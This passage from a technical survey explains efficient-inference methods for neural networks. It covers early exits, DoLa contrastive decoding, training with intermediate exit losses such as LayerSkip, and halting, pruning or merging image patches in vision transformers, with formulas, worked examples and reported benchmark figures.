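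The tests of the system covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and questions about passages with the older model T5-Large. In the classification tasks, the instructions defined arbitrary labels, such as "river" for world news, and the false examples contradicted them, so a model that followed the examples answered incorrectly under the instructions. The average harm stayed within the tolerance for every task and model.

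At a tolerance of 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than the version that counts improvements as zero. The earliest exit was layer 16 of 32, so exiting early could skip at most half the layers of an ordinary full run. The larger reduction is only possible if the other version often needed a second run without the examples. Wynn and colleagues had ruled out earlier exits because the first half of the network often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

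On the passage questions, the system fell back on an answer without context for 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the fallback was better than the early exit 71% of the time. The fallback is fairly selective, but the system still based its answers on 97% of the misleading passages.

### When late layers add the facts

DoLa, a method for making language models more factual, is based on the idea that late layers are more reliable than earlier ones. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that LLaMA-7B's predictions of names and dates kept changing in the last few layers, while its predictions of function words settled around the middle. They concluded that late layers add factual knowledge, and designed DoLa to amplify what those layers add.

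For each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from the final one by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It then scores each candidate $v$ by

$$\log \frac{p_L(v)}{p_M(v)},$$

and converts the scores into probabilities. In this invented example, the model is naming the capital of Washington State:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
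| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7.0 | 89% |

The full model would answer "Seattle", but DoLa chooses "Olympia" because its probability grew. The ratio can also reward unlikely tokens, so DoLa excludes any with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability. An unlikely token could still win. If "Tacoma" rose from 0.001 to 0.05, it would pass the limit and have the highest ratio, 50.

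Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the share of truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 percentage points for four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Generation took at most 8% longer with DoLa. They note that DoLa can't correct false information that the model learned in training.

DoLa has not worked as well on many later models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *Steering off Course*, using the best settings for each. The table gives results for six of them, without and then with DoLa. They also found that the original multiple-choice evaluation had treated DoLa's scores as log probabilities without normalizing them, which can favour answers because of their length. Correcting this reduced the gain for LLaMA-7B in the last column from 23 points to 11.

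| Model | Top choice is true | Probability on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for DoLa. On a test where models pick the factual continuation of Wikipedia text, DoLa raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 63.9% to 67.4% and Gemma-7B's from 60.5% to 63.3%, but lowered Gemma-2-2B's. DoLa's results seem to depend on both the model and the test.

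DoLa and early exits help with different errors. DoLa can help when an early guess is a common association and the correct fact appears later, as with Seattle and Olympia. An early exit can help when the model already favours the right answer and late attention copies a false one from the prompt. DoLa would make this second kind of error worse. If copying raised a false label from 40% to 60% and lowered the correct one from 60% to 40%, DoLa would raise the false label further, to 69%.

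Neither method can help much if the right and wrong answers become readable at the same layer. Da Silva and colleagues found this pattern on TruthfulQA, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer.

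## What does training with exit losses change inside a network?

Ordinary training scores only the last layer's prediction. An earlier layer can therefore hold the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode, or produce a wrong answer that later layers correct. To make early exits usable, designers often add exit losses, which also score the predictions of intermediate layers. These losses make early predictions much better, but they also change the network and sometimes make its final predictions worse.

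### A loss at every layer

Let $J_\ell = -\log p_\ell(y)$ be the loss at layer $\ell$ when $y$ is the correct token. The joint loss is a weighted sum over the layers:

$$J = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, J_\ell .$$

In ordinary training, $w_L = 1$ and the other weights are zero. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) use weights that rise in proportion to depth, $w_\ell = 2\ell/(L(L+1))$. In a 12-layer network, this gives the last layer 15% of the total weight and the first layer 1.3%. When they tried equal weights, the early layers improved but the last layer got worse.

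The effect on an early layer is easiest to see from the gradient at its residual stream:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_\ell} = w_\ell \frac{\partial J_\ell}{\partial h_\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} w_k \frac{\partial J_k}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

The sum over later layers rewards features that those layers can use, including features that later tokens will need. Ordinary training has only one such term, for the last layer. The term in front of the sum rewards an answer that is readable at layer $\ell$ itself. If all layers share one unembedding and we ignore normalization, this term moves $h_\ell$ in the direction

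$$e_y - \sum_v p_\ell(v)\, e_v ,$$

where $e_v$ is the unembedding's vector for token $v$. Suppose the correct token is "Paris" and the layer gives "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.3 and "the" 0.2. The direction is then $0.5\,e_{\text{Paris}} - 0.3\,e_{\text{Lyon}} - 0.2\,e_{\text{the}}$. Ordinary training wouldn't penalize "Lyon" at this layer as long as the last layer got the answer right. The exit loss does, so it discourages a network from leaving corrections until late.

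### How an early exit can harm the last one

A layer has limited capacity, and the features that work best for an immediate prediction may not be the ones that later layers need. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, measured this conflict by adding one intermediate classifier to a convolutional network and giving its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. They tried six positions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the extra classifier lowered the final accuracy by up to 7% relative to a network without it, and earlier positions lowered it more. They suggest that the early layers discard information that doesn't help the nearby classifier, and later layers can't recover it.

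The same experiment did much less harm to a DenseNet, in which every layer receives the separate outputs of all the layers before it. If one layer discards information, a later layer can still get it from an earlier layer's output. A ResNet also has connections that skip layers, but it adds each update to a running total instead of keeping the outputs separate. A transformer's residual stream is also a running total, so it might have some of the same trouble.

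MSDNet, the researchers' own design, uses dense connections and also addresses a problem specific to image networks. Early convolutional layers process fine detail, while a classifier needs coarse features that summarize the whole picture. In the ResNet, the accuracy of intermediate classifiers jumped just after the layers that shrink the image. MSDNet computes fine and coarse features side by side from the first layer, and its classifiers read only the coarse ones. Transformers need this less because attention can combine information from the whole input in any layer.

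*Finding the SWEET Spot* (2023) found a similar conflict in transformers trained on limited data. Separate models, each trained for one depth, were on average 2.3% better than exits of the same size within a shared network. The paper attributes the gap to the exits' losses updating the shared weights in conflicting directions, and proposes giving each exit its own set of weights that the other exits' losses don't update. Even without this change, the shared network balanced speed and accuracy better than the separate models did, because using separate models adds overhead.

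### The LayerSkip recipe

*LayerSkip* first examines an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama model completing a Python function. On this one prompt, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. One prediction was "range" at layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers, although a programmer would find it easy to guess.

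They tried to make the model depend less on its later layers by changing its training in two ways. With layer dropout, training randomly skips some layers for some sequences. If we count layers from 0 to $L-1$, the chance of skipping layer $l$ is

$$p_l = p_{\max}\,\big(2^{\,l/(L-1)} - 1\big),$$

which is zero for the first layer and $p_{\max}$ for the last. With $p_{\max} = 0.1$ and 32 layers, a layer halfway up is skipped about 4% of the time, and a sequence misses about 1.4 layers on average. When training a model from scratch, the researchers also raise these rates gradually from zero.

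Layer dropout makes the model tolerate scattered missing layers, but it almost never removes the whole upper half at once, as exiting halfway does. The exit losses train the model directly for that case. All layers share the model's unembedding, and later layers' losses get larger weights because those layers can predict more accurately. For a 32-layer model with the settings used for Llama2-7B, the weighting formula would give the last layer 11% of the total weight and the layer halfway up about 2% if all the exits were active together.

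Activating every exit at every step slowed training and lowered the last layer's accuracy, so the researchers used one of two schedules. A rotating schedule activates every $R$-th exit and shifts the selection by one layer at each step. With $R = 8$, a 32-layer model computes four sets of predictions per step instead of 32. A gradual schedule starts with the last layer's exit and adds earlier exits one at a time until all are active, by halfway through training.

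### Early and final accuracy after LayerSkip

The researchers continued pretraining Llama2-7B with this recipe for 52 billion tokens and Llama3-8B for 419 billion. The table shows results before and after this training, read at layers 16 and 32. All figures except perplexity are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 2, layer 16 | Llama 2, layer 32 | Llama 3, layer 16 | Llama 3, layer 32 |
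|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 1,900 → 8.12 | 4.32 → 4.30 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 5.63 → 5.38 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 31.5 → 43.8 | 57.0 → 56.6 | 28.0 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 59.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 38.9 → 40.2 | 46.0 → 43.1 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 66.5 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.6 → 11.8 | 58.5 → 56.8 | 0.0 → 14.8 | 65.5 → 62.5 |

Training with exit losses greatly lowers the middle layer's perplexity, but the model still can't answer most open questions from there. It can produce fairly ordinary text at layer 16 even when the facts aren't yet available. Exiting early lowers multiple-choice scores less. The researchers point out that these tests require one token from a few options, while an open answer needs several tokens in a row, any of which can be wrong.

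The last layer loses little in Llama 2 but more in Llama 3, where accuracy on GSM8K word problems falls from 54.2% to 45.0%. The exit losses may not be the only cause, because the comparison is with the original models, which didn't get the extra training. The new training text could have lowered some scores and raised others. A fairer control would continue training on the same text without exit losses. The researchers made such a comparison for models trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens. Early layers again improved, while the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others.

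They suspect that Llama 3 lost more because its middle layers were so much harder to read to begin with. A perplexity of 110,000 is close to what uniform guessing among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give, and on a selection of books the figure was 269,000, which is worse than guessing. A readout does worse than uniform guessing only if it assigns high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that the unembedding is misreading the vectors, whether or not they also lack information.

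Ordinary pretraining on more tokens seems to make the middle layer's predictions worse. The researchers trained a 24-layer model for 50,000 steps with three batch sizes, for totals of about 26, 52 and 105 billion tokens. With more tokens, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose sharply. Exit losses prevented the rise, and layer dropout reduced it. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that intermediate scores in Pythia-12B became less like the final ones during pretraining.

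### Speed with and without a check

Even after this training, stopping early without a check works badly for general text. When Llama2-7B exited at layer 8 to summarize news articles, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per second, but its ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, fell from 0.079 to 0.012. The published speedups of 1.34x to 2.16x therefore come from self-speculative decoding, in which the remaining layers check the early tokens. For Llama2-13B, another method that drafts by skipping middle layers and needs no retraining was faster on one summarization task (1.48x against 1.34x) and slower on another (1.56x against 1.81x).

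Unchecked exits did much better on a narrow task. The researchers fine-tuned a 24-layer model to convert requests to a digital assistant into a structured format. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Training | Layers run | Exact matches | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 85.9% | 36 ms |
| *LayerSkip* | 18 | 83.3% | 28 ms |
| *LayerSkip* | 12 | 79.4% | 19 ms |
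| *LayerSkip* | 6 | 62.9% | 10 ms |

The ordinary model got no exact matches when the researchers removed layers. The exit-trained model scored 82.9% when its later layers checked every token, so the training itself lowered the score by 3 points. Stopping after layer 12 lowered it by another 3.5 points and nearly halved the time per token. The exit losses had five times the scale used for Llama2-7B's general training, which presumably does less harm when the model has only one task to learn.

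### Protecting the final prediction

The safest way to protect the last layer is to freeze the original network and train only the exits. *EE-Tuning* (2024) does this for large language models, as *Shallow-Deep Networks* did for image classifiers in its main analysis. The exits can then use only the information that the frozen layers already contain. If an early layer hasn't retrieved a fact, training the exit won't make the layer retrieve it.

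Separate exit heads give each layer more freedom in how it represents the answer. They also add many parameters to a language model, because each head must produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a separate classifier on each of GPT-2's 12 layers would raise the model from 117 million parameters to 542 million. A shared unembedding avoids the extra parameters but requires every layer to represent the answer in the same format.

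*BERxiT* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) lets the exit losses change the whole network, but alternates between training steps that use only the final layer's loss and steps that use the joint loss. Jiang and colleagues adopted this schedule because training on the joint loss alone reportedly lowers the last layer's performance. With their weights and 12 layers, alternating raises the last layer's average share of the loss from 15% to 58%.

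Another option is to add the exits late in training and give their losses little weight. Bae did this with Gemma models converted to run the same block of layers twice. After the models had adapted to this design, he trained them on 15 billion more tokens, adding a loss with a small weight on the first pass's output. The first pass's predictions improved significantly, and the final predictions didn't get worse. It isn't clear that the same weight would work in an ordinary transformer, where the early and late layers have different parameters.

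### Measuring the change in the layers

Jiang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without exit losses. In most tests, they used DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer, and applied its final classifier to every layer. With exit losses, the vectors at earlier layers were more similar to the final ones, early predictions were more accurate, and more images saturated in early layers. GPT-2 showed the same general changes after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

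They also measured "effective depth", the first layer at which accuracy reaches a chosen level. Exit training lowered it from 12 layers to about 7 on the CIFAR-10 training images. In ordinary networks with 6, 9 or 12 layers, accuracy kept rising until the last layer, so a network trained only at its output may spread its computation over however many layers it has. When cut to 6 or 9 layers, the exit-trained 12-layer network was slightly more accurate than ordinary networks built with that many layers.

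On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ordinary network classified 80.28% of the images correctly. With exit training and a confidence threshold, accuracy fell to 77.96% at an estimated speedup of 1.36 times. Separate classifiers reached 78.32% at 1.42 times. The loss of about two points can't be attributed to the training alone, because it combines any damage to the final layer with mistakes made by stopping too soon.

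These measurements don't show how much of the computation moved to earlier layers. An exit loss could make a layer compute the answer sooner, or it could convert information that was already there into a form the classifier can read. Sharing one classifier made the layers more similar to each other than separate classifiers did, but accuracy at each layer was about the same, which suggests that format matters. Similarity alone also doesn't seem to be enough, because accuracy in the early layers barely improved when Jiang and colleagues used a penalty for differing from the final vector instead of exit losses.

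Another experiment might help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers froze networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Accuracy across the layers was again higher in the exit-trained network, so the exit losses hadn't made the early layers useless for other tasks. The description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether they fitted a new classifier at each layer or applied one classifier to all the layers. If they fitted a new one at each layer, the result is evidence that the early layers contain more usable information, but if they used only one, the improvement could still be due to format.

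### The jump at the last layer

Exit losses don't make all the layers alike. In many language models, the residual stream changes direction only slightly in each middle layer and then sharply in the last. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure the change in a layer by

$$\Psi_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)\big),$$

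which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it reverses. The jump rate at the last layer is the increase in this value from the layer before, multiplied by 100 (or zero if there is no increase). In Pythia-1B, it grew from 1.03 a fifth of the way through pretraining to 11.2 at the end. The number of updates matters as well as the amount of text. Two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens had jump rates of 1.93 after 20,000 large updates and 7.24 after 200,000 smaller ones.

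In a Llama model trained with LayerSkip, the middle layers learn to produce readable predictions, but the last layer still rotates the residual stream vector much further than they do. A readable early prediction therefore doesn't mean that the residual stream has reached its final state.

Shibata and colleagues suspected that a jump means the model relies too heavily on its last layer, and they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

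$$J = J_L + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, \Psi_\ell, \qquad w_\ell \propto e^{\alpha \ell}.$$

This penalty only discourages large turns, mostly near the end of the network. It isn't an exit loss, because it never reads a prediction from an intermediate layer or compares one with the correct token. With $\alpha = 1$, about 63% of the weight falls on the last layer. Penalizing the last layer alone moved the jump to the layer before it.

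With this setting, the penalty reduced the last layer's jump rate to zero in models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, the last layer's average displacement fell from the equivalent of an angle of about 32 degrees to about 5 degrees, while most of the first 26 layers turned the vector slightly more than without the penalty. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 47.5% to 48.5% in the smallest model, from 55.8% to 56.2% in the middle one and from 60.2% to 60.8% in the largest. The penalty thus improved the final predictions modestly, whereas exit losses often make them slightly worse.

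In a model without a jump, the top token may not stop changing at an earlier layer. Shibata and colleagues measured directions and final accuracy, neither of which shows when the top token stops changing. Kaplan's results on the similarity of adjacent layers, described earlier, are a reason to doubt that it happens sooner. Reading both versions of the model with a tuned lens would show whether it does.

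### Exit-trained models and ordinary ones

The two DeiT-S networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, but the ordinary network reached its effective depth at layer 12, while the one trained with exit losses reached it at about layer 7. This shows that a network can be trained to produce most of its predictions by layer 7. It doesn't show that the ordinary network had already computed those predictions at layer 7, or that its later layers did nothing.

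Late settling in an ordinary model is equally weak evidence that the task requires many layers. Training may not have pushed the model to finish sooner, as the rising accuracy of the 6-, 9- and 12-layer networks suggests. One could test what exit training changed by fitting separate tuned lenses to an ordinary model and an exit-trained copy that has seen the same text. If predictions settled at the same layers in both, exit training would mainly have changed the format of the early layers. If they settled earlier in the exit-trained copy, some of the computation would probably have moved to earlier layers.

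Continuing to train Llama3-8B with exit losses made layer 16 far easier to read, but the model's full-depth score on MMLU also fell by six points, so at least 6% of its answers must have changed. Because the retrained model answers some questions differently, its settling layers may not match the original's. A study of where an existing model's predictions settle should therefore use a readout that leaves its weights unchanged.

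## How do vision transformers stop processing image patches partway?

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Cutting a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a vector and adds another vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any particular part of the image. In every layer, the class token takes in information from the patches through attention. After the last layer, the model predicts the label from the class token.

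A vision transformer makes one prediction from many patches, and not every patch has to go through every layer. A patch of plain sky might contribute nothing more after three layers, while one showing a bird's eye might matter in all twelve. Halting ends the work on one patch while the others continue, whereas an early exit ends the work on the whole image. Halting also avoids the missing cache entries that cause trouble in language models, because a classifier doesn't generate later tokens. Attention works with any number of patches, so the model can leave a halted patch out of all later layers.

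### A running total of halting scores

The best-known halting rule comes from *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016). Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time, and Graves let them repeat their computation on an item before moving to the next. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same rule to layers instead of repetitions.

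For one patch, let $h_\ell$ be a halting score between 0 and 1 that the network computes after layer $\ell$. The patch halts at the layer where the scores add up to about 1:

$$N = \min\Big\{n : \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} h_\ell \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\}, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{\ell=1}^{N-1} h_\ell, \qquad \rho = N + R .$$

Here $R$ is the remainder and $\rho$ the ponder cost. Graves set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, which lets the network halt after a single step if the first score is high enough. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

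| Layer | Halting score | Total so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The patch halts after layer 4, with a remainder of 0.4 and a ponder cost of 4.4. In the last column, the remainder replaces the final score so that the weights add up to 1. Graves uses these weights to average the states from all four steps.

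Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty $\tau$ times the ponder cost. A small change in the scores usually leaves the number of layers $N$ the same but changes the remainder, so $N$ can't guide training by itself. If the score at layer 3 rises from 0.3 to 0.68, the ponder cost falls from 4.4 to 4.02. At 0.69, the total reaches 0.99, so the patch halts one layer sooner and the cost drops to 3.7. Graves ignores this jump when computing gradients.

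A more obvious design would treat each score as the probability of stopping at that step, as Elbayad and colleagues' translation model does, and penalize the expected number of steps. Graves found that a network trained this way keeps the expected number low while still running many steps. It gives the first step a score just below the threshold, so most of the probability falls there, then gives the next steps zero and halts much later. It also makes the last state very large, so it dominates the average despite its small weight.

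The rule helped most with deciding whether the number of ones in a list is odd, a task that needs several steps. Without the rule, a small network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a low enough penalty, its error rate fell below 5%. On Wikipedia text the gain was small, but the network used more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the ends of words and sentences. Results depended heavily on the penalty, and Graves had no principled way to choose it.

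### A-ViT

Yin, Vahdat and colleagues (2021), in *A-ViT*, apply this rule to each patch separately. They don't add a network to compute the scores. They use the first number in the patch's vector, $x$, and set

$$h = \text{sigmoid}(5x - 10).$$

If the entry in a patch's vector that sets its halting score is 0, the score is about 0.00005, and if the entry is 2, the score is 0.5. A patch therefore halts early only if the layers have learned to raise this entry. Setting a randomly chosen entry to zero lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average, so the model can use one entry for halting with little loss of accuracy. Computing the score with a separate network raised accuracy by 0.06 points but slowed the model by 12.6%.

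During training, the system sets halted patches to zero and blocks attention to them, which leaves the computation unchanged. At inference, it removes them. The weighted average from the table applies only to the class token, because the patches affect the prediction only through attention. A halted patch never returns, unlike in Mixture-of-Depths.

Like Graves, Yin and colleagues found that the ponder cost alone gave poor control over speed. They added a loss that pulls the average halting scores at each layer towards a bell curve centred on a target layer. With a target of layer 9, this raised accuracy by 6.4%. Using the bell curve without the ponder cost lowered accuracy by more than 2%. The designers therefore partly choose the average depth, and training mainly determines how many layers each patch gets.

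The tests used ImageNet and two sizes of the 12-layer DeiT. Each cell gives the figure without and then with halting.

| Model | Accuracy | Billions of operations | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 71.3% → 71.0% | 1.2 → 0.8 | 2,100 → 3,400 |
| DeiT-S (small) | 78.9% → 78.6% | 4.6 → 3.6 | 800 → 1,100 |

In the tiny model, a patch went through 7.23 layers on average. Stopping all the patches at once with Graves's rule gave the same accuracy but took an average of 10.01 layers, so much of the saving comes from letting patches stop separately. Yin and colleagues also trained an ordinary DeiT-T with only eight layers. It ran about as fast as A-ViT but was 1.4 points less accurate, which is good evidence that choosing a depth for each patch is worthwhile.

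A user who replaced an ordinary DeiT-S with A-ViT would lose about 1.2 points of accuracy, more than the small loss Yin and colleagues report. Other papers report 79.8% for the ordinary model, but Yin and colleagues got 78.9% because they trained it without mixup, a method that blends images and didn't work with halting.

The paper has also appeared under the title *AdaViT*, the name of a separate method from a team led by Lingchen Meng. That method chooses which attention heads and whole layers to use, as well as which patches.

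### Keeping 70% three times

A simpler approach fixes the number of patches in advance and only chooses which ones to keep. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*, place a small network before layers 4, 7 and 10 of DeiT-S. It scores each remaining patch from the patch's own vector and an average over all the remaining ones. Their system, DynamicViT, usually keeps 70% of the patches at each of these three stages. After stage $s$, the number left is

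$$m_s = \lfloor 0.7^s \times 196 \rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Layers | Before rounding | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 196 | 196 |
| 4–6 | 137.2 | 137 |
| 7–9 | 96.04 | 96 |
| 10–12 | 67.23 | 67 |

Rounding always starts from the original 196. Taking 70% of the previous whole number would give 95 and 66 at the last two stages.

The model runs $3 \times (196 + 137 + 96 + 67) = 1{,}488$ patch-layers instead of 2,352, a saving of 37%, which matches the reported saving in arithmetic. Rao and colleagues describe the method as pruning 66% of the patches, but only the last three layers run with that many removed. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.3%, and the model processed 54% more images per second. *Dynamic Spatial Sparsification for Efficient Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) keeps the same three stages and extends the approach to convolutional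 networks.

The decision to keep or drop a patch has no useful gradient, so training uses Gumbel-Softmax, a way of sampling decisions that still lets gradients through. Additional loss terms keep the share of remaining patches near its target and the outputs close to the original model's.

Removing patches gradually gives higher accuracy for the same total computation. Dropping 75% of them in one step gave an accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for two stages and 79.3% for three.

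### Pruning by attention

The attention a patch receives from the class token looks like a measure of the patch's importance, and the model already computes it. In each attention head, the class token's update is $\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention patch $i$ receives and $v_i$ is its value. *Not All Patches are What You Need* (Liang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) introduces EViT, a method that adds no parameters. EViT averages $a_i$ over the heads and keeps the patches with the highest averages. It combines the rest into a single vector, $\sum_i a_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector representing patch $i$, and this combined vector continues through the network with the patches that remain.

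When EViT kept 70% of the patches at each of three layers, it reached 79.5% accuracy and ran 50% faster than DeiT-S. Combining the other patches instead of discarding them changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points across five keep rates, sometimes lowering it.

Attention is only a rough guide to a patch's importance. A patch can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is small. It can also influence the prediction through its effect on other patches, which the class token's attention doesn't measure.

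Rao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing patches with the same amount of computation. Their learned network scored 79.3%, class-token attention 78.1% and random choice 77.5%. But Liang and colleagues got 78.5% with attention on a DeiT-S that they hadn't retrained, so Rao and colleagues' attention baseline was probably weak. The training also differed, since Liang and colleagues trained EViT from scratch for 300 passes through the data, while Rao and colleagues adapted an existing model for 30. These results don't show that a learned network is better than attention for choosing patches.

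Retraining may matter more than the choice of rule. When Liang and colleagues kept only half the patches at each stage, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 73.8% without retraining, but only to 78.4% with it (78.5% when they also combined the dropped patches). An ordinary DeiT-S relies on patches that a retrained model doesn't need, so the number of layers a patch needs depends on training, as it does for a prediction.

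### Merging similar patches

ToMe, which Bolya and colleagues published in 2023, merges similar patches instead of ranking them by importance. Two patches of the same blue sky may have nearly identical vectors, so their average can replace both. If each had an attention score of $s$, their combined weight would be proportional to $2e^s$, but the merged patch has only $e^s$. Adding $\log 2$ to its score restores the original weight.

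Merging causes errors when the patches differ in a way that matters. In *Find the Fungible*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, for the colour of a jacket in a photograph of two people and a snowboard. The model answered "Blue". It gave the same answer after the researchers averaged all the patches showing the two people into one vector, but answered "White" when they included the snowboard in the average.

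Fu and colleagues' system, Varest, predicts where objects and text begin and end and avoids merging image tokens across those boundaries. With an average of 32 image tokens per layer instead of 576, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 92% of its performance with Varest and 67% with ToMe. Fu and colleagues trained the model to work with Varest but not with ToMe, so the boundaries may account for only part of the difference.

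### Which patches go first?

In the examples shown by Yin et al., Rao et al. and Liang et al., the methods mostly remove background patches and keep those showing the object. A-ViT, for instance, keeps patches of an animal's eyes and fur until late and halts patches of the surrounding sky or sea earlier. On average over many images, patches near the centre stay longest, because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

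That average pattern isn't a good rule for individual images. When Rao and colleagues kept patches at the same positions in every image, accuracy dropped to 73.4%, below the 77.5% for random selection. A random selection usually leaves some patches on the object wherever it is, which may be why it did better.

Choosing at random which patches to drop works surprisingly well in classification because neighbouring patches often show much the same thing. It works far worse when the answer depends on a small detail. Varest uses a learned selection to drop image tokens halfway through the language model, and Fu and colleagues replaced that selection with a random one. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, scores fell by about 17 points on questions about documents and charts, but by less than 0.1 points on questions about whether an object was present in a photograph.

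A dropped patch may still have been essential, because other patches can pick up its information before it is removed. In A-ViT, background patches take part in the first layers before the model halts them. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the system removed the patches showing the trees a question asked about, and the model still answered correctly. Enough information about the trees had apparently moved to other tokens by the middle of the network. Their learned selection also kept the same patches for an unrelated question about the same image.

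### Do harder images keep more patches?

DynamicViT and EViT keep the same number of patches for every image at a given setting, so harder images can't keep more. This makes the running time predictable, but Liang and colleagues warn that it can remove parts of an object that fills most of the picture.

A-ViT can use more layers for some images than for others. Yin and colleagues show two groups of images that the model classifies correctly, and patches halt about five layers later on average in one group than in the other. The images whose patches halt earlier have plain backgrounds, while the others have detail spread over the whole picture.

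Yin and colleagues call the two groups "hard" and "easy", but they sorted the images by depth, so the comparison can't show that hard images get more layers. The images that get more layers may just be busier. A crowded photograph of a zebra could be easy to classify, while a photograph of a small, blurred bird against an empty sky could be hard even though most of its patches would halt early. Testing for a link between difficulty and depth would require a separate measure of difficulty, such as how often people disagree about the label. Prediction depth wouldn't work for this because it measures when the label settles, not how much of the image is still in use.

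Halting also affects some classes much more than others. Accuracy on muzzles fell from 58% to 38% and on sewing machines from 80% to 62%, while accuracy on thrones rose from 56% to 74%. The ImageNet validation set used for these figures has 50 images per class, so each change amounts to nine or ten images. Yin and colleagues picked the most extreme of 1,000 classes, and some changes of this size could be due to chance. Still, accuracy on particular objects can fall by more than the average of 0.3 points.

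### When every pixel needs an output

Some tasks, such as labeling every pixel in segmentation, need an answer for each part of the image. With DynamicViT's usual setting, 129 of the 196 patches never reach the last layer, so the model has no final vector from which to label them. Rao and colleagues leave such tasks to future work, and Yin and colleagues tested only classification.

A model could reuse each halted patch's vector from the layer where it stopped, as language models copy the state of a token that exits early. The final stage would then receive vectors from many layers and would probably need training to use them. The model could instead fill in halted patches from neighbouring ones, but it would lose small objects whose patches had all halted.

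After merging, every patch still has a vector, but all the patches in a merged region share the same one. Fu and colleagues measured how well such regions preserve the outlines of objects. They reconstructed each object from the regions it covered more than half of, then divided the area shared by the reconstruction and the true object by the total area the two covered. This ratio averaged 54% with 32 regions per image and 80% with 224. A model that gave each region a single label would blur many outlines even if it chose the labels well. These figures are for regions that follow predicted object boundaries. With boundaries based on a less suitable measure of similarity, the ratio for 32 regions fell to 26%.

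### Video

Halting could save more computation in video, where there are many more patches. Eight frames of 196 patches make 1,568, and attention across all of them compares 64 times as many pairs as it does for one frame. *HaltingVT* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) applies A-ViT's halting rule to video. It also adds a short network in front, which processes all the patches and keeps only those that receive the most attention from the class token. The table shows results on Mini-Kinetics, a set of short clips of human actions.

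| Patches kept by the first network | Accuracy | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| No first network | 71.5% | 31.8 |
| 30% | 71.0% | 14.9 |
| 50% | 72.4% | 21.1 |
| 70% | 73.3% | 26.3 |

Keeping 70% of the patches was more accurate than having no first network, and Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that redundant patches can harm recognition. But accuracy rises with the share of patches kept, the opposite of what one would expect if removing them helped. The first network's own two layers might account for the gain. Running it with all the patches kept would show whether they do.

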